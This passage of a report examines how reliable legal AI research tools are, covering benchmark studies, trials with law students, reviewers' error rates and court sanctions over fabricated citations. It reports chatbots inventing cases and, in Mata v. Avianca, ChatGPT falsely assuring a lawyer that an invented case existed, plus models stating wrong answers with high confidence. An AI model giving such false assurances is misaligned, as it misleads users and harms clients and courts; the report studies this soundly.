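Pfeifer said that LexisNexis's own analysis showed far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers had used a broad definition, and that an upgrade in late April had fixed many of the problems. But LexisNexis (2024) also advertised the first version of the study as independent evidence that Lexis+ AI "significantly outperforms" its rival's product.

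Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, responded to the rerun by saying that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real questions. Two lawyers marked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. He thought Stanford had used kinds of questions that Westlaw customers rarely or never ask. That could explain some of the difference, since Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use. But it can hardly explain all of it, because the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, which are their main use. Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its marks, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure.

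Dahn wrote in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024) that customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. Even if the 90% accuracy figure was right, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

Dahn argued that most errors do little harm. If an answer is right but its reference is wrong, a lawyer who opens the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Both sides agree that reading the source exposes the problem, so their disagreement is about whether busy lawyers will read it. Dahn wrote that "100% of answers need to be checked" even if errors fell to 1%.

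### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, has published two comparisons of legal products with lawyers. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and building a chronology, and marked the answers automatically. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), it reported on four assistants: CoCounsel, Harvey, Vincent AI and Oliver. Harvey did best overall. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports that Harvey scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents and matched the lawyers' 80.2% on chronologies. These tasks mostly involve documents that the user supplies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the products find the law.

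Vals AI held legal research back for a separate report, *VLAIR* (October 2025). Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings contributed 200 questions with model answers, and Vals later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. In July 2025, Vals tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

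At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They gave up to three points for accuracy (A), three for the quality of the sources (S) and two for presentation (P), which produced a percentage:

50 × A/3 + 40 × S/3 + 10 × P/2

The AI products averaged between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers averaged 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialist products. The specialist products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for their sources, so access to a legal database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

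Some serious weaknesses don't show in the averages. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. The AI products also received more zeros than the lawyers, some because of technical faults or because the products failed to find the right documents. The lawyers tended to write short answers, and their marks suggest that they often lost points for leaving out details rather than for getting the law wrong.

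One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some mistook it for a property question. Another question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate non-profits. The AI products scored at least 80%, while the lawyers scored 18% because they left out most of the exceptions.

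Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the reported lead is only five to nine points. The figures must come from different comparisons, and the overall scores are safer to rely on.

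The choice of products is a bigger limitation. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, so any company expecting a poor score could leave. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex said the test was not designed for enterprise tools. LexisNexis had also pulled out of every other task in the first report, as Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* notes. The October results therefore do not cover the research tools that most American lawyers know. Vals also discloses that at least one participant was its customer, though blind marking by outside evaluators reduces that concern.

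### Why the two studies point different ways

Differences between the Stanford study and the Vals report may help explain why the first makes legal AI look unreliable and the second makes it look better than lawyers. They have no specialist product in common, and more than a year of rapid progress separates them. The Stanford study looked for hard questions, including some with false premises and some about law that had recently changed. Vals asked firms for typical questions. It also told the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", which spared them the part of legal research that involves working out which jurisdiction matters.

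The scoring method may matter just as much. An answer could state the law correctly and clearly, cite some of the expected cases, and rest one key point on a case that does not support it. The Vals scheme would give that answer full marks for accuracy and presentation and one point out of three for its sources, for a total of 73%, above the lawyers' average. Stanford's definition would count the same answer as a hallucination. The Vals score is the better guide to how much useful material an answer contains, while the Stanford measure is the better guide to how often a lawyer would get into trouble by pasting an answer into a brief.

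The Stanford study also did not test lawyers on the same questions, so its error rates of 17% and 33% do not show whether a junior lawyer would have made fewer mistakes.

### Tests of newer tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the Stanford results describe old products. LexisNexis has since released the Protégé assistant, and Thomson Reuters has released a new version of CoCounsel. Independent tests have not kept up with these releases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that such tests appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks.

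The most direct recent evidence concerns surveys of state law, which lawyers use to compare a rule across states. Both big publishers sell AI tools that they say can produce a survey in minutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. They used the US Department of Labor's tables as the answer key. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop.

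| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often. On the food stamp question, it wrongly reported that 20 states had the power, often because it misread child support laws. Protégé missed most of the provisions it was supposed to find. Both commercial tools scored lower on F1, which combines precision and recall, than a program that answered yes to everything would have.

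Protégé's answers also depended on how many states the user searched at once. When Afane and colleagues asked 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, a limit its customers also face, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other systems.

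The comparison with STARA is less fair because the researchers corrected the answer key for STARA but not for the commercial tools, which had made too many apparent errors to check. Of the 181 provisions that STARA seemed to have invented, 135 turned out to be real, and the government's lawyers had missed them. In a sample covering three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms and 3 of Protégé's 8 were also right. If those proportions held throughout, correcting the key would add about four points to Westlaw's accuracy and two to Protégé's. Some of their "no" answers, which the old key marked as right, would also become wrong. The commercial tools would probably still be much less accurate than STARA.

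The errors in the key show that people make mistakes in this work. A team of government lawyers spends more than six months on these tables each year and still missed at least 135 provisions.

Thomson Reuters has published more favourable results for CoCounsel. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company test of 50 assignments that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. These results are impressive if they hold up, but the company chose the tasks and the post gives no error rate.

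Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, also writes that a real case cited for the wrong claim can be more dangerous than a fabricated one. The Stanford researchers made a similar point in 2024, while Dahn thinks wrong references do little harm. Courts have already seen such errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer used CoCounsel to prepare briefs that cited real authorities but misquoted them. Demir notes that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

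## How lawyers and law firms check AI work

When a research tool gets a case wrong, the lawyer who reads the draft is the last safeguard before filing. Lawyers miss things too, so the number of false citations that reach a court depends on the reviewer as well as the model:

false citations filed = false citations in the draft × share the reviewer misses

In the Princeton study, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if it drafts a brief with 20 citations and a reviewer catches 90% of the false ones, the filed brief still has about a 12% chance of citing a case that does not exist. The reviewer would have to catch about 96% to bring that chance below 5%.

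### How often people miss errors without AI

Debt cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County give some idea of how well legally trained people check documents under pressure. When a defendant does not respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check its papers against more than a dozen legal requirements. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so usually nobody else looks for mistakes. The files average about 55 pages, and the staff lawyers have around four minutes for each one.

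*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused, for example because the debt was too old or an essential document was missing. In 10%, the amount was too high, and 32% had errors that the company requesting the judgment should have corrected first. Because the audit covered only approvals, it couldn't measure how often staff wrongly turned a company down.

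More time helps, but reviewers still disagree. The law students who did the audit spent about 14 minutes on each case and followed detailed written guidelines. Two students checking the same case still disagreed 12% of the time about whether the papers proved the date of the last payment and met the deadline for suing. The researchers therefore had three students mark each case and took the majority view.

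They then built an AI assistant for this job and tested it on 66 law students. For each requirement, it recommends a decision and highlights the supporting passage or table in the original file. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than students who worked alone, and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62%.

The highlighting may matter as much as the recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly examining it. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which AI explanations made this bias worse, while giving users evidence they could check reduced it. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved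 neither speed nor quality.

### Trials of law students working with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. Law students using GPT-4, which was already famous for its bar exam score, worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The exam score was therefore a poor guide to how much GPT-4 would improve the quality of its users' work.

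In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested newer tools in autumn 2024. They gave 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan six assignments that a junior lawyer might receive, including a client email, a legal memo, a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool. The researchers rotated the conditions so they could compare all three on every assignment.

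Law professors marked the students' work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). The students themselves reported how long they took. The registry entry dates from December 2024, more than six weeks after the experiment's listed end date, so it protects less than usual against researchers choosing their measures after seeing the data.

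The results below come from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which covered the first version of the paper.

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, where there was one | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in productivity, on five of six assignments | 38–115% | 34–140% |
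| Hallucinations in submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Quality improved on four of the six assignments, though not on the non-disclosure agreement. Most of the gain was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, students also wrote deeper analysis on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The one clear improvement came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document that the researchers supplied. A supervisor who judges drafts partly by how polished they look could therefore trust AI-assisted work more than its accuracy justifies.

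The researchers calculated productivity by dividing each quality score by the minutes taken, so a student who saved ten minutes by not looking up a citation counted as more productive. The reported productivity gains are larger than the other rows can easily explain. Even if o1-preview's best quality gain and best time saving had come on the same assignment, productivity would have risen by only 78% (1.28/0.72 = 1.78). The researchers probably averaged the students' individual ratios, so a few very fast students could have raised the average. In the later version of the abstract, Schwarcz and colleagues give the range as 50% to 130%.

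The hallucination counts are more useful here because they measure what remained after students did whatever checking they chose to do. If everyone finished, students used each tool on 254 pieces of work, so the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and the 3 with Vincent AI affected at most about 4% and 1% of that work, respectively. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students working without AI produced about as many hallucinations as those using Vincent AI. The difference between the two tools is suggestive but not conclusive, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time if they were equally error-prone.

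### AI at the start of a task and at the end

Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published a follow-up trial in April 2026. About 100 students acted as associates at a law firm and worked through one unfamiliar problem, about restrictions that stay attached to goods when they are resold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, lists the stages:

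1. Summarise the legal rule from five sources, in up to 75 minutes. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory in ten minutes, without AI.
3. Write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation in up to 60 minutes, without AI.
4. Revise the memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

Students who had used AI in the first stage wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and went on to write better memos without AI. The researchers had expected them to understand the law less well and to struggle once they lost AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage in the memos disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first summary, which suggests that it came from a better grasp of the rule. It probably also helped that the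 researchers had told the AI group to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions.

The last stage went less well. Students with weak memos tended to improve them, but some of the strongest memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise. He calls this speculation, but it's plausible because people rereading their own work tend to see what they meant to write.

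Part of the effect may be statistical. A very high mark usually reflects some luck with the marker, so the memo's next mark will tend to be lower whoever revises it. Weak memos' marks tend to rise for the same reason. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no unaided revisions for comparison. The researchers' advice not to use AI when exhausted or short of time still seems sensible, though lawyers often finish briefs in that state.

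### Whether people know when to check

Lawyers could spend much less effort checking AI work if the tools sounded less sure when they were wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) took the facts of 60 established cases and removed identifying details such as names and dates. They then asked three chatbots to decide each dispute under Indian contract law and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

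| | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

A user who checked only the answers scoring 8 or less would have missed all of Meta AI's errors and more than half of ChatGPT's. All three systems did worst on ten questions about a 2018 change in the law, with accuracy between 50% and 70%. John and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have inflated the scores, because it told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict.

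The researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits but did not test whether students know when legal AI is wrong, which is the question in the second half of the paper's title. Just over half said they only sometimes check AI output against another source. About 82% knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71% had received no formal training in using AI ethically.

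Students who had encountered fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that encountering fake citations makes people more careful. The survey fits the reverse explanation equally well, because a student who never looks up a citation won't discover that it is fake. If so, some of the 21% who reported no fake citations had received them without noticing.

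### Johnson v. Dunn

Butler Snow, a firm with more than 350 lawyers that defended Alabama's prison system, knew the risk but still filed five false citations from ChatGPT. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the state's former corrections commissioner. The citations were in two routine motions that the firm's lawyers filed for Dunn in May 2025, one asking to question Johnson under oath and the other demanding documents and answers from him.

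The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) goes through the citations one by one. The motion cited *United States v. Baker*, 539 F. App'x 937, to support broad rights to gather evidence. A different case begins on that page, and the real *Baker*, in another volume, is about a criminal sentence. The only *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* that anyone could find was a traffic case from 1939.

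Three lawyers were in a position to stop the citations.

| Lawyer | Position | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves | Partner and assistant head of the practice group | Added the citations from ChatGPT without looking them up |
| William Cranford | Wrote the first drafts, signed and filed both motions | Checked the additions for grammar and typing errors |
| William Lunsford | Partner and head of the practice group | Did not read the first motion and briefly scanned the second |

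Reeves wanted support for two legal points he was already confident about. One was that boilerplate objections don't work. He had started using ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and his son's choice of college, then moved on to background research for cases. He returned the edits to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning.

In June 2023, the firm's general counsel had warned every lawyer that AI output could look well researched and be completely wrong. The accompanying policy forbade lawyers from using such tools for research without written permission from a practice group leader, and it required a full check by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restriction. Lunsford, whose permission he needed, had never received a request.

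The group's working habits left a gap that the policy did not cover. Cranford told the court, "I do not typically check citations that are added" by his two supervisors. Lunsford said that whoever adds a citation is responsible for verifying it. This arrangement works only if partners always check their own additions, because nobody else will. If three lawyers each independently missed one false citation in five, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all of them (0.2³ = 0.8%). At Butler Snow, each lawyer relied on another, and all five false citations got through.

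Johnson's lawyers noticed the problem and told the court three days after the second motion. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself before ordering the firm to explain.

### The sanctions and the firm's escape

In July 2025 Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She imposed no fine. Courts had been fining lawyers for fake citations for two years, and she thought the continuing new cases showed that fines and embarrassment were not enough.

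Butler Snow had pointed out that the motions stated the law correctly and that real cases supported the same points. Manasco called this luck and refused to treat the lawyers more leniently because of it. She reasoned that leniency would encourage other lawyers to use unverified AI whenever they already felt sure of the answer, as Reeves had done.

Judge Manasco released Butler Snow without a penalty. She found that the firm had acted reasonably by warning its lawyers early and adopting a policy, and that it had responded to the failure with a costly investigation. The type of motion also helped the firm. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something close to it. She found that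 the three lawyers, who had made no effort to check, met that standard and that the firm did not. The same policies might not have protected the firm if the motion had been of a different kind, since Butler Snow had itself cited the rule on shared responsibility in its first response.

### What the audit of 2,400 citations can show

Lunsford told the court that he had worked with Reeves for more than a decade and knew of no other time Reeves had added a citation without validating it. Manasco was unimpressed because Lunsford had described no procedure that would have revealed other instances. The firm got better evidence by auditing its own filings.

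Butler Snow (2025) told the court that its staff had reviewed 52 dockets (the court's file for each case) in which any of the lawyers named on the two motions had appeared since April 2023, 40 of which contained legal citations to check. The firm found no more AI fabrications, then paid another large firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review using Morgan Lewis's own methods. A team including 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no invented authorities and no citations that misrepresented real ones. Judge Manasco said the two reviews reassured her that she did not need to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her district.

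Finding nothing in 2,400 checks doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. The chance that n independent checks find no false citation is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for a brief with n citations. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit. For small p, the solution is very close to

p = 3/n

When a check finds no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a check.

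| Unit | Number checked | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 2,400 | 0.13% |
| Filing | 330 | 0.9% |
| Docket | 40 | 7.5% |

The 0.13% figure is half the rate that would keep a 20-citation brief below a 5% chance of a false citation. But the rule assumes independent checks, and these were far from independent. The audit followed a handful of lawyers, and Lunsford testified that he and Reeves took most of the authority they added from earlier briefs. A case that appears in ten filings therefore counts as only one independent check. AI errors also tend to cluster, as they did here, with four in the first motion and one in the second.

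A standard correction for such clustering divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of citations in a docket, here 60, and ρ measures how alike citations in the same docket are, from 0 to 1. Nobody knows ρ for legal briefs. With a modest value of 0.1, the 2,400 citations are worth about 350 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.9%.

The audit's scope weakens the result further. It covered federal courts in Alabama and the appeals court above them, but not state courts or federal trial courts elsewhere. Lunsford had a hearing in a federal court in Georgia the same week that Manasco called him in. The audit also began in April 2023, when the lawyers joined the firm, but Reeves said he had used AI only since about March 2024. By his account, nearly a year of the filings dates from before he could have made this mistake.

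The audit's clean result also excludes the failure that prompted the audit. With the five false citations and two motions added back, about 0.2% of the citations and 0.6% of the filings were bad, and the citation rate is above the supposed upper bound of 0.13%. But adding them back biases the estimate against the firm, since nobody would have done the audit without the failure. The true citation rate for these lawyers could be above or below that bound.

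The audit's main limitation is that most of the 2,400 citations probably never came from AI. Reeves and his colleagues swore that they had not used a public chatbot to find authorities for any other filing. If that is true, the audit is good evidence that the two motions were an isolated event, which is what the judge needed to know, but it shows almost nothing about how well Butler Snow's lawyers catch AI errors. The lawyers caught none of the five citations known to have come from ChatGPT, all of which were in the two motions.

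### When a second review fails

Butler Snow's lawyers barely reviewed the citations. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, reviewed a filing a second time but still missed errors that came to light in April 2026. The firm required AI training and had a policy that its lawyers did not follow. As in Alabama, opposing counsel found the mistakes, and the firm then reviewed its work again.

A second review adds much less than it seems to if the second reviewer assumes the first was careful. Suppose each reviewer would catch 90% of false citations. If they work independently, 1% get through. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, either because those errors are harder to spot or because the reviewer trusts a colleague, 5% get through. Automated checkers like those Liu and colleagues tested have many faults, but they check a senior partner's citations the same way as a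 trainee's.

Both firms did their reviews after being exposed by an opponent. A court can also order an audit, as one did in *Billups v. Louisville*. The judge can then decide which filings to include, instead of leaving that choice to the firm under suspicion.

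## What court decisions on fabricated citations show

Few firms publish audits of their filings, so most of what outsiders know about AI errors in court comes from judges' written decisions. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

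Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel reviews Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it did so without naming any cases. When he then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", ChatGPT made up cases and holdings.

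The false cases stayed in front of the court for almost three months before anyone admitted where they came from:

1. On 1 March 2023, Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief, because Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court. LoDuca had read it for style and looked up none of the cases.
2. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.
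3. On 11 and 12 April, Castel, who had searched for the cases himself, ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them.
4. On 25 April, LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had invented. He had obtained extra time by saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.
5. On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.
6. On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

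A quick read of the excerpts would have exposed the problem. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* starts as a woman's claim over a man's death and continues as a different man's claim over an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz could not find *Varghese* when he looked for it, but told the judge he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Dahl and colleagues later found that other models also tend to confirm invented cases.

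Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. Because he had started the sanctions process himself, he could punish the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith. He found that they had, because LoDuca had signed without any inquiry, Schwartz had ignored strong signs that the cases were fake, and both had misled the court. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He added that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

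GPT-4's bar exam score cannot have misled Schwartz, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, thirteen days after LoDuca filed the brief. Schwartz used an older model, of the kind that got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right.

### Three appeals decisions from 2026

Three years later, federal appeals courts were handling errors that were harder to spot. In February, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* over false quotations from real cases. The Sixth Circuit followed with *United States v. Farris* (2026) in April, and the Ninth Circuit with *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) in June.

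| | *Fletcher* | *Farris* | *Lnu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the briefs | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | 3 false quotations, 2 misdescribed decisions | 2 invented cases, 3 false quotations, 2 misdescribed decisions |
| Who noticed | The judges | The judges | The lawyers found the invented cases, the judges found the rest |
| First explanation | Faulty online versions of the cases | Unchecked AI drafting | Typing errors |
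| Penalty | $2,500 | Removal from the case, no pay for the appeal, referral for possible discipline | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the court |

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, was defending a colleague whom a lower court had sanctioned for failing to investigate a client's claims. Her brief said that one case had reversed a sanction, when it had upheld one. She said she had relied on free case databases, but the judges looked through the case summaries on three of them and found none of her quotations. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank. Hersh's side had won the appeal a month earlier, because the court thought her colleague deserved a better chance to defend his investigation.

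In *Farris*, the first clue that AI had drafted the brief was its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with no disciplinary record in 40 years, had told an employee to upload the case documents to CoCounsel, and he then worked on its draft for six hours. The brief still claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a tougher sentence for a ringleader, when the court had upheld it. Howe promptly admitted everything, and the Sixth Circuit did not fine him, but his client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

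The lawyers in *Lnu* ran an immigration practice in which law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments. Mike Sethi signed the briefs and William Rounds argued the case, but they did not normally check the citations. When Rounds found that two of the cases did not exist, Sethi told the court they were typing errors. He said "*Eduardo v. Garland*", for example, should have been *Udo v. Garland*. *Udo* is a real case, but it has a different volume and page number and did not support the point. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible. The Ninth Circuit said it suspended the two men because of this repeated lack of candour. It also ordered everyone at their firm to declare for two years, under penalty of perjury, whether AI had helped with each filing.

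The Ninth Circuit held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, not when they use AI to research or draft. Most of the violations therefore did not depend on whether a person or a program had invented the cases. The judges also said that not every typing error breaks the rules. Their order contains two errors. It gives the hallucination rates in the Stanford study as 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis, but Magesh and colleagues found the reverse. It also once cites volume 336 of a California reporter for a case that it correctly places in volume 114 elsewhere.

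Fines have varied since *Mata* rather than rising steadily. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the sanctions and costs came to about $110,000, but two of the three appeals courts imposed fines of only $2,500 per lawyer. Six months away from a court where they regularly appear would cost most lawyers far more than $2,500. In these decisions, the penalty depended more on what the lawyers said after someone noticed the errors than on how many errors there were.

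### An imaginary case in an English prosecution

In England, a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. She relied on *R v J*, a 2024 decision that does not exist, and referred to it three times in her written reasons. She later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers objected that the principles she had described were not in that case either.

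Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" in October, according to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. On whether it affected the outcome, they wrote, "Our firm answer is no." They considered the question to be whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the criticisms of those principles. The lawyers in *Lnu* gave a similar explanation and lost the right to appear for six months. Much of the difference is probably because the English judges were reviewing the decision to prosecute, not the prosecutor's conduct.

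The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that the false citation came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said it has a strict AI policy with human checks for accuracy. Such a policy is hard to apply when AI text appears in an ordinary search, because the person reading it may not think of that as using AI.

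### How Charlotin's database works

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, has collected cases like these since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 by late November 2026. He relies on referrals, targeted searches, and software that extracts and tags information. His collection covers dozens of countries, but it is most thorough for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Differences in case counts between countries therefore mostly reflect access to records.

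Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and describes these as a judgment call. The collection is not meant to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

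Charlotin applies his rules for inclusion loosely. One early entry is about a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Another, from Manchester in May 2023, comes from a press report, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. Read strictly, his rules would exclude the English prosecutor's case, because the judgment does not mention AI.

Each entry covers one decision, however many false citations it involves. This is sensible because counts of false citations differ, even for *Mata*. The lawyers admitted to six invented decisions, Elrod counted seven, and Charlotin lists ten, plus seven real cases that the lawyers misrepresented.

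### Who gets caught

Most of the American entries involve people without lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the US cases that Charlotin had collected by 9 October 2025 and found that 160 (58%) involved self-represented litigants and 114 involved lawyers. By 18 February 2026, the number of US cases involving lawyers had more than doubled, to 239 according to Elrod.

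Pfefferkorn then looked up the law firms in the 114 lawyer cases. Because some cases involved more than one firm, she counted 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn also describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so their lawyers would make up most of the list even if all lawyers were equally careful. Testing whether small-firm lawyers are more careless would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Small firms do have fewer people to check a draft, but the large firms that filed false citations in Alabama and New York had plenty.

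Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts criticised four times in 30 days.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Claude in five and Lexis's tools in three. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also found that the lawyers and litigants who submitted hallucinations had mostly used chatbots. These figures don't show which products are safer, because ChatGPT may appear most often only as a result of having more users. The 34 cases may also be unrepresentative, since lawyers who have to explain a fake case may be more or less willing to name a free chatbot than an expensive research tool.

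### Whether the number of cases is falling

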